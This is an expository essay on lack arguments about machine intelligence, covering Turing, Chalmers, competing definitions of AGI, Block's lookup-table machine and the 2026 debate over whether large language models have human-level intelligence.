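# What human-level intelligence is said to require, and how to judge the claim that an AI lacks it

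## The argument that AI lacks something intelligence requires

Human-level artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine's ability to do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any present system has it, and about whether any machine could. Critics often pick out something that people have and machines do not, and conclude from its absence that machines cannot think. A familiar example is that thinking requires a body and a language model has no body, so a language model does not think. Other critics make the same argument about a model of the world, feedback of the kind found in brains, or a stable self. An argument of this kind is a lack argument, and the feature in question is a candidate requirement, written as X.

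### The form of the argument

With X in place of the body, the argument has three lines:

1. Whatever is intelligent has X.
2. This system lacks X.
3. So this system is not intelligent.

The form is valid, so if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be too. In symbols, ¬I follows from I → X and ¬X. Someone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny either that intelligence requires X or that the system lacks it.

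If intelligence requires X, then X is a necessary condition, and nothing can be intelligent without it. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. Fuel is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since a fire also needs oxygen and heat. The argument that an AI isn't intelligent because it lacks X depends only on X being necessary. A single intelligent being without X would show that intelligence doesn't require it. Finding X in a machine removes one objection to calling it intelligent, but doesn't show that it is, since other objections may remain.

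The argument is also valid only if X means the same thing in both premises. If a "body" is any physical equipment for sensing and acting, then a robot controlled by a language model has one. If it is a living body, the robot lacks one, but the critic has to explain why thinking needs a living body in particular. An argument that uses the broad meaning in the first premise and the narrow meaning in the second looks valid but isn't.

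Line 3 concerns one system at one time. Critics often want more than this, namely that AI *cannot* be intelligent, and the premises do not give it to them. A lawyer has to be able to read, and a two-year-old does not read, but the child may still become a lawyer. To reach "cannot", the critic must add that systems of this kind could never have X. The critic must also hold that any possible intelligence would need X, and not merely that the intelligent animals on Earth happen to have it. (In modal logic, with □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", ¬◇I follows from □(I → X) and ¬◇X. It does not follow if the second premise is only ¬X.)

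Few people would claim certainty for either premise, and two fairly strong premises can still leave a rather weak conclusion. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a system lacks X, and 80% sure that a system without X is not intelligent. Multiplying the two gives 64%, which is the lowest confidence in the conclusion consistent with those figures. The true figure may be higher, because a system that does have X may fail to be intelligent for some other reason.

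### Turing, Lovelace and Dreyfus

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) addressed arguments of this form when there was hardly any AI research. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed the objections he expected, including a group he called "arguments from various disabilities", in which the speaker grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but says that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

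Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for such statements, and he guessed that they were generalizing from a poor sample. A person has seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines in general must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought many of the limits came from the very small storage of the machines people knew.

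Turing also examined some of the X's individually. Machines "cannot make mistakes" only in the sense that an abstract machine, by definition, never breaks down. A machine that draws conclusions by induction will sometimes draw false ones. A machine that helps to write its own programs, or predicts the effect of changes to its own structure, is in some sense the subject of its own thought. But he noticed that such explanations seldom persuade anyone, because once people hear the method, it seems too mechanical (Turing's word is "base") to count. X then becomes something that is supposed to lie behind the ability the critic first named, and the critic has yet to say what that is.

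Turing replied separately to Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree, a later writer on computing, that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality but did not prove that it lacked any. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that had originality.

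Some people make the stronger objection that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of teaching or well-known general principles. If original work cannot grow out of either, people may not be capable of it. He had made a similar reply to an argument from mathematical logic. Logicians had proved that for any given machine of a certain type there are questions it must fail to answer correctly, but nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. In both replies Turing asked whether people themselves meet the requirement, which is still one of the most useful tests of such arguments.

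The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a reason to think that intelligence requires the feature computers lack, which Turing had found missing from such arguments. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) criticised programs that worked from explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that no list of facts settles which of them matter in a given case, and that adding a rule about relevance only raises the question of when to apply that rule. On his account, people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation, where a body with its own skills and needs makes some things stand out, while a computer has neither a body nor a situation. It is less clear how far his argument applies to networks that learn from examples, and most current arguments that AI lacks something are about such networks.

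### What a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, and now often on images and sound, to predict the next token. A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one; "unhappiness" might be split into "un", "happi" and "ness".

Nearly all well-known LLMs are transformers. A transformer turns each token in its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the numbers at one position with information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Activity within a run goes only from input to output,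 but the model's output becomes part of the input to the next run.

This first round of training produces the base model, which does little except continue whatever text it receives. The deployed system is the product people use. It has had further training, for instance on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. It may also have a search engine, a place to run code, files that serve as memory, and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. Many deployed systems produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes and reads before it answers.

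A critic who says that an AI system lacks something has to specify which system. A base model cannot keep notes or look anything up, but many deployed systems built on the same network can.

### Chalmers's challenge

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) turned the lack argument into a challenge. He asked anyone who thinks that LLMs are not conscious to name a feature X that LLMs lack and without which a system probably isn't conscious, and to give good reasons for both claims. He asked those who think LLMs are conscious to name an X that LLMs have and that makes consciousness probable. He first gave the text as a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

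He discussed six candidates for the missing feature:

- *Biology.* Consciousness needs carbon-based life, or the particular electrochemical processing of a brain.
- *Senses and embodiment.* A model without senses or a body has no grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for.
- *World models and self-models.* The model represents text and not the world, and represents its own processing poorly if at all.
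- *Recurrent processing.* A transformer is almost entirely feedforward, while many theories of consciousness give feedback a central role.
- *Global workspace.* Standard LLMs do not seem to have a store of limited capacity that gathers information from many specialised processes and makes it available to them all.
- *Unified agency.* An LLM can take on many personas and often seems to have no stable goals or beliefs of its own.

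Chalmers thought the six objections differed in strength. The objections from biology, and perhaps from sensory grounding, are doubtful because consciousness may not need those features, while the objection from world models is doubtful because LLMs may have them. He found the objections from recurrence, the workspace and unified agency the strongest, since it was reasonably plausible both that consciousness needs these features and that the LLMs of the time lacked them. He also allowed that there may be requirements nobody has thought of. But he judged every obstacle except perhaps biology to be temporary. Simple systems with most of the features already existed, and he restated the objections as things for engineers to build.

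All of this was about consciousness, by which Chalmers means subjective experience. He distinguishes it from intelligence, which he takes to be, roughly, the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour. In some respects consciousness requires less than human-level intelligence does, since most researchers think that mice are conscious and nobody thinks they have human-level intelligence. So a requirement for one is not automatically a requirement for the other. Even if the global workspace theory is right and nothing is conscious without a workspace, a system without one might still be able to plan a project or prove a theorem. A critic who says that it cannot needs a separate argument.

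### The survey of 2025 and the dispute of 2026

People now use the same candidates to argue that AI lacks intelligence. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, discusses one of them, embodiment. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, describes a school of research which holds that embodiment is essential to intelligence in any agent that has to act in a real environment. But he writes that so far there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to embodied machines that perform at human level or beyond.

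The panel also surveyed researchers. Sceptics often cite the finding that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was about making current methods larger, and it covered all of them, not only LLMs. A respondent who expects AGI to need one new idea, and expects that idea next year, could have given the same answer as one who thinks AGI is impossible.

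AAAI received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Academics made up 67% of respondents and corporate researchers 19%. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on embodied AI, where the panel warns of self-selection. The 76% may likewise come from only part of the sample, so it needs some care. It is fair evidence that in early 2025 many people in the field expected scaling to fall short, but not of which X they thought was missing. The answers on reasoning come closer to showing that, since 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work on explicit rules and logic.

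Eleven months later, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite view in *Nature*, arguing that it does. The piece is an invited comment and reports no new experiments. Its four authors come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, and they reached their position over a year of discussion, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. They compare machines with individual people. Since no person is free of error or competent in every field, they argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. They also argue that it doesn't have to work the way a human brain does or exceed what humans can do.

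As evidence, Chen and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, of the kind that Turing's game tests. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans.

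They also answer ten objections, several of which are lack arguments. To the objection that LLMs have no bodies, they reply, as Johnson reports, that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and was no less intelligent for it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires movement and speech, but Hawking did have a body and senses, so a critic can accept the example and still hold that those are necessary. To the objection that LLMs state falsehoods with confidence, they reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases. They say autonomy makes a system riskier but not more intelligent. Another objection is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, without understanding. Anyone can test this objection, because such a system should fail on problems that are really new.

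Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the authors' qualified conclusion that present systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once certain confusions are cleared up and anthropocentric bias is avoided. Critics have replied in print. A critic could accept the answer to every listed argument that AI lacks something and still reject the conclusion, by holding that a reasonable standard would be higher.

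## Deciding what "human-level intelligence" means

Whether LLMs are intelligent "by reasonable standards" depends on the standard, and the choice of standard can settle a lack argument before anyone examines a system. If intelligence means success in reaching goals, a system without goals is unintelligent by definition, but goals may not matter at all if intelligence means giving good answers. Anyone judging a lack argument should therefore first ask what exactly the critic concludes the system is not. Four definitions come up often in this debate, and each requires measuring something different.

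### Reaching goals and learning skills

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most general of the four in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists and found that most describe an individual succeeding at something in an environment it does not fully know. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning, planning and learning as causes of that success. They decline to list which of these an agent needs, because some agents might succeed through capacities that people lack.

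Their formula turns the summary into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks an action given everything the agent has perceived and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a computable process that takes in actions and sends back perceptions and rewards.
- E is the set of all such environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
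- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The choice matters because a different set of weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation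 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

The goal enters the formula as reward. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. This choice about what to measure makes pursuing a goal part of the definition. The scale has no mark for "human level", and finding one would require testing people in the same environments.

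The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher on a task the less familiar the task is, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed. He counts these against the system because developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough of either. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge become equally good at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

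Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about how much learning efficiency matters to intelligence. In a passage that a commenter at Daily Nous quotes, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took a single year. Chollet could agree but reply that this is a point about chess skill, not intelligence. Needing far more text than a child does therefore counts heavily against LLMs on his definition but hardly at all on theirs.

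### Comparing machines with people

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities, divide each into narrower ones, and adapt tests designed for people. For example, one reasoning test is a card-sorting task in which the system must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

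Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand and two graders may differ. Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
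| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models, so the score of 57 is for a system from the summer of 2025.

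The total depends heavily on the choice to add the scores. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because one of its scores is zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a simple sum can hide a crippling weakness, and they advise reporting all ten scores.

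According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in a standard list of 16. They say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Anyone who thinks the mind can't be separated from the body will object to this definition, whatever an AI scores.

Chen and colleagues also compare machines with people, but without scoring them. They begin with the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs enough breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. They set no exact threshold for "enough" and judge it against clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack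 it even though they calculate well.

Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency. The definition takes human abilities as its standard, yet Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to require bodily movement, which is a human ability. They could answer that moving about is not a cognitive task, but then whether a body matters depends on what counts as "cognitive".

### One system under four definitions

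A system could give expert answers, in text, to questions in any field, yet act only when asked and begin each conversation with no memory of the one before.

By the ten-ability definition, this system is not an AGI. It scores zero for storing long-term memories, so its total cannot exceed 90, however well it does in physics or law. It is less clear whether it matters that the system acts only when asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-ability measure excludes autonomous agency but leaves open whether performance on request is enough.

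Chen and colleagues don't think it matters that the system waits to be asked. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they picture as giving accurate answers only when someone consulted it. Their view also follows from the definition, since a task still counts if it is done on request. The system's lack of memory is harder to judge. Nearly everyone can recall last week's conversation, but a defender can treat the system's inability to do so as one gap among a great many abilities. The system would probably pass, but that depends on a judgment about how much breadth is enough.

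On Chollet's definition, intelligence depends on how quickly a system learns something new. The expert answers alone are not evidence of intelligence, because they may only reflect a vast amount of training. The system might still learn quickly within a single conversation, from examples that the user types in, but only a test could establish that.

Legg and Hutter's formula produces a score but sets no passing mark, and the score depends on how someone connects the system to its environments. If each perception reaches the system as a question, it responds every time and can earn rewards, but if it waits for a person to ask, it does nothing in most environments and gets only the rewards an idle agent would. Under this definition, knowledge the system doesn't use adds nothing to its score. The lack of lasting memory lowers the score wherever rewards depend on events before the current conversation,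 but the formula gives no practical way to calculate by how much.

A critic and a defender could therefore agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. More testing would not settle the disagreement, so they would have to argue about which definition suits their purpose. For example, someone who wants a colleague for a year-long project has more reason to require memory than someone who wants a second opinion.

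### A machine that looks up its replies

These definitions judge a system mainly by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent. He granted his opponents a generous definition of conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, and then described a machine that meets it as a counterexample.

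Block imagines a large team that writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the next one, and so on for an hour. The machine responds sensibly to anything the interrogator types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of beforehand.

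Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His example shows only that behaviour produced by at least one kind of process is not intelligent. He did not think the process had to be human. If Martians behaved as we do, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their psychology worked quite differently.

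The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the two sides together type 40 words a minute for an hour, and half of the words are the interrogator's. The interrogator then types 1,200 words. With only ten reasonable choices for each word, the table must cover 10¹²⁰⁰ different series of questions. After four minutes, or 80 words of questions, it needs about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system of ordinary size that converses well about anything therefore cannot have stored all its replies. It must work most of them out from something far more compact. This applies to an LLM too, even one with a trillion adjustable numbers.

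In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to argue against the Nature comment, and he thinks its size doesn't matter. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, it is an open question how small such a system might be, and that LLMs prove it can be much smaller than the universe. But his point about LLMs assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. Block's machine does refute the claim that good conversation guarantees intelligence. To use it against LLMs, a critic would have to show that they share whatever makes it unintelligent. Block admitted that he could not say much about what that is, only that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires.

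### Benchmarks and reliability

Several published replies to the *Nature* comment accept that behaviour is relevant but deny that AI's behaviour is good enough. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

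Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on similar material, which raises scores without improving performance in slightly different settings. They cite medical tests in which models answered correctly even with key information missing, yet gave unstable answers after small changes. They also cite a comparison in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

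Most of this criticism, though, supports harder tests of behaviour. Testers can check for robustness and misplaced confidence by rewording a question or removing the evidence and seeing how the system responds. If models pass those tests, this part of the criticism fails. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that LLMs lack persistent goals, but that matters only if the definition of human-level intelligence requires them. Their economic evidence, such as a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, reflects how firms use AI as well as what it can do.

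Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, generalises the worry about training. Engineers build LLMs to produce the signs we use to recognise thought, so he calls it circular to judge LLMs by those signs. This is a good reason to distrust any test that developers could have trained for, but it applies less to problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models have produced correct proofs for some open mathematical problems, but attribute these to fast search and recombination of known techniques.

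It is also hard to say how new a problem must be. In the discussion of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader argued that LLMs only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen. Another replied that the space of possible inputs is so large that almost anything new counts as going beyond the examples, and that the distinction may no longer be useful.

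By late 2026, the dispute is more about reliability and independence than peak performance. The best systems answer expert questions in many fields, write working software and solve some previously unsolved problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index compares models with each other and does not measure how close they are to human performance. The best systems also still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state things that are untrue. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded on its test of factual knowledge, but it did worse than the leading models on hallucination. People also still set most of the tasks, even when a system then works through many steps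 by itself.

### Circular definitions and black boxes

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) attacks Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, which relies on the idea of "cognitive tasks". If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, Feser says, the definition is circular. He also finds it too broad, because an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, much as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. In his view, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, while skill at mathematics or language is a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

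Chen and colleagues can avoid circularity by listing the tasks. Tasks such as "prove this theorem" and "translate this letter" can be described without mentioning intelligence, and clear human cases can guide which tasks to include. Feser's complaint about imitation is harder to answer, since a list of tasks does not define what makes a performance genuine. But his own definition also needs a test, and if reasoning from one proposition to another shows in what a system does, LLMs may pass. Feser denies that they could, because he thinks that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, and that their designers aim only at mimicry. But neurons also respond to physical signals, so he needs a further argument that human thought is more than neural activity.

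In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. He says that we do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that LLMs do it by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

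No machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. People might also fail it if neuroscience were ever complete, and nobody would conclude that they had stopped being intelligent. We can know that developers trained a network to predict tokens without knowing what it learned in order to predict them well. Vannacci grants that the network's internal steps are difficult to retrace.

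Maudlin makes a more persuasive version of the objection at Daily Nous. He says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation, and we should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. He compares this to judging whether something in a grocery store is real fruit. A quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been working hard on convincing imitations. He is right that a model's origin is relevant, and that the same conversation may be weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a person. A careful shopper would cut the fruit open. The equivalent for an LLM is to give it problems unlike anything in its training data and to examine the processing inside the network.

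## Checking whether the missing feature is defined in terms of intelligence

Once a critic has said what "intelligent" means, the next step is to check how they define the missing feature. If it is only another name for intelligence, or for some part of it, the critic has given no reason to conclude that the AI lacks intelligence.

Molière made fun of this mistake in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). The play ends with a mock examination in which a candidate doctor has to explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. His answer is true, but anyone who has seen opium work already knows it, and it doesn't help predict which other substances will have the same effect. Nineteenth-century chemists did better by isolating morphine, opium's main active ingredient, which they could detect in a plant without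 testing whether the plant put anyone to sleep.

A lack argument can go wrong in the same way. If the examiners had asked why tea does not put people to sleep, the candidate could have said that tea lacks the dormitive virtue. A critic who says that an LLM doesn't really understand because it lacks genuine understanding gives the same kind of answer.

### Five faults

People in this debate often use "circular" for three different errors. An explanation is circular if we can define or detect the feature only through the capacity it is supposed to explain. Someone begs the question by assuming something that only people who already accept the conclusion would grant. A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it.

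The most direct way to argue in a circle is to give the capacity a second name and say that AI lacks it. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a thought of Paris is about Paris. John Searle, a longtime critic of claims that machines understand, distinguished two kinds. A thirsty person's desire for water has intrinsic intentionality, while the French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has only derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who use it. The philosopher Emma Borg holds that LLMs lack the intrinsic kind, and that it may therefore make no sense to say they think. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that LLMs have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote Searle's explanation that by the intrinsic kind he means "the real thing as opposed to the mere appearance of the thing". If that were the whole definition, a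 critic would be saying that LLMs do not really think because they lack the real thing. Searle does add that sentences, pictures, "etc." are not the real thing. Cappelen and Dever reply that, to rule out LLMs, the "etc." would have to include an LLM's states and exclude ours, and they see no principled reason why it should.

A critic can also define X by the effects it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Shannon Vallor writes that AI has no world model, which she describes as a commonsense "grasp and flowing awareness" of how things work and fit together. She says people use it to carry knowledge from one situation to another and to solve truly novel problems. If a world model is whatever lets people solve novel problems, then saying that AI can't solve them because it has no world model is circular in the way Molière mocked. To avoid this, a critic would have to say what the grasp consists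 of, so that someone could look for it in a system before seeing how the system does on novel problems.

Sometimes the definition is fine, but the only evidence that X is missing is that the system failed. Early LLMs often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, and many people took this as proof that the models understood nothing. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that LLMs process text as tokens of several characters and have no direct access to individual letters. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of inference the performance–existence fallacy. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. If a critic infers from a wrong answer that X is missing, and then explains the wrong answer by the absence of X, the explanation is circular and adds nothing to the observation that the system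 failed.

Failures can still be good evidence. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he failed when his questioners did not know the answer. Investigators found that he was responding to the questioners' slight movements instead of doing arithmetic, and they could predict when he would fail. Cappelen and Dever accept that this kind of finding is evidence against having a mind, both for Hans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. They think LLMs are different because their abilities are much broader and more flexible.

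Another fault is to build humanity or life into the definition. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, describe an extreme version, in which cognition is by definition a human capacity and what LLMs lack is simply "humanness". Critics can also include milder versions by accident. For example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that learning a language relies on "the ability to be aware of what another human is attending to". Cappelen and Dever note that, taken literally, this would rule out communication between dolphins. Such a definition begs the question unless the critic can explain why thinking requires being human or alive. It is not circular, though, since anyone can check whether something is human without first deciding whether it is intelligent.

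Gilestro gives the example of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 a committee of eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her to find out whether she had really written it, and they signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote: "Religion, indeed, has produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had inferred the deficiency from who she was. He stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the argument, not the moral situation. The comparison doesn't show that today's critics are wrong, because LLMs differ from people in many ways and one of those differences might matter, whereas there was no relevant difference between Wheatley and other poets.

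Finally, a critic can change X every time a system meets it. In his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, posted in February 2024, the computer scientist Aaronson complained that people treated chess as the height of human strategic insight until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They then said the same of Go until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and next asked for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aaronson had bet a friend $100 that an AI would achieve this by 2026, and Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal performance in 2025. Gilestro describes a similar history in research on crows, where sceptics attributed successive feats of tool use to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation.

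A critic who would add a new requirement whatever an AI achieved is making an unfalsifiable claim. But changing a test is sometimes right. Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do almost nothing else, which showed that excellent chess does not require general intelligence. Gilestro agrees that a single revision can be reasonable. A critic who changes a test should be able to say what the old one failed to measure, and should apply the new one to people as well.

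### Arguments that name no feature

Some critics never say what an AI lacks. Aaronson mocks "the religion of Justaism", whose followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy (their X is what the system is, not what it lacks). The critic shows that an LLM continues text but gives no reason to think that is all it does. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it does not follow that he was just that. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

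Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the same mistake the redescription fallacy. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. They say such an argument needs evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently incapable of the capacity in question. This seems right. "It's just a pocket calculator" is a good reason to doubt that a device can write poems, because we know what a calculator's circuits can do. "It's just a next-token predictor" is a much weaker reason, because it describes the task and not the method. A program that predicts badly by always repeating the last word and a mathematician who continues a half-finished proof are both predicting the next token.

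Hussain and colleagues draw a related analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". But pursuing a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They admit the analogy is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment was perhaps richer than internet text. They also note that developers now often train LLMs further on other objectives, although most of the data and computing power still go into prediction.

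Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers build and train LLMs to predict tokens, but argues that this alone does not clearly answer some straightforward questions about what the models do. One reason is that the description fits every output equally well. A model predicts the next token whether it gets a sum right or wrong, so token prediction cannot explain the difference.

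A more careful critic might claim, much as Vannacci does, that prediction fully explains everything an LLM does, so there is no need to appeal to understanding. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and they ask whether "everything" includes understanding a question. If it does, the critic has conceded that LLMs understand; otherwise, the critic has assumed that they don't. A critic could make a real argument by starting from something both sides accept, such as the text a model produces, and explaining it without mentioning understanding. But the critic would then have to supply that explanation, and "it predicts tokens" is only the beginning of one.

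### Defining the feature by behaviour or by structure

A critic who names a missing feature can define it behaviourally, by what a system with that feature can do, or structurally, by how such a system works inside. Each kind of definition has a different difficulty.

Suppose a critic says that an AI fails at ten-step tasks because it cannot plan. If "planning" means completing tasks with many steps, this explanation only restates the failure. Defining planning as storing a sequence of future steps before taking the first one avoids this problem, and researchers can look inside the network for such a sequence. But the critic must also show that ten-step tasks require one. A system might complete them by choosing each step after seeing the result of the last.

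But a behavioural definition is circular only when it defines X by the same behaviour that X is supposed to explain. The critic could define planning as the ability to say, before starting a task, what the eighth step will be, and then test whether systems with this ability complete more of the long tasks. They might not, so a positive result would be informative, although it would not by itself show that the ability is necessary.

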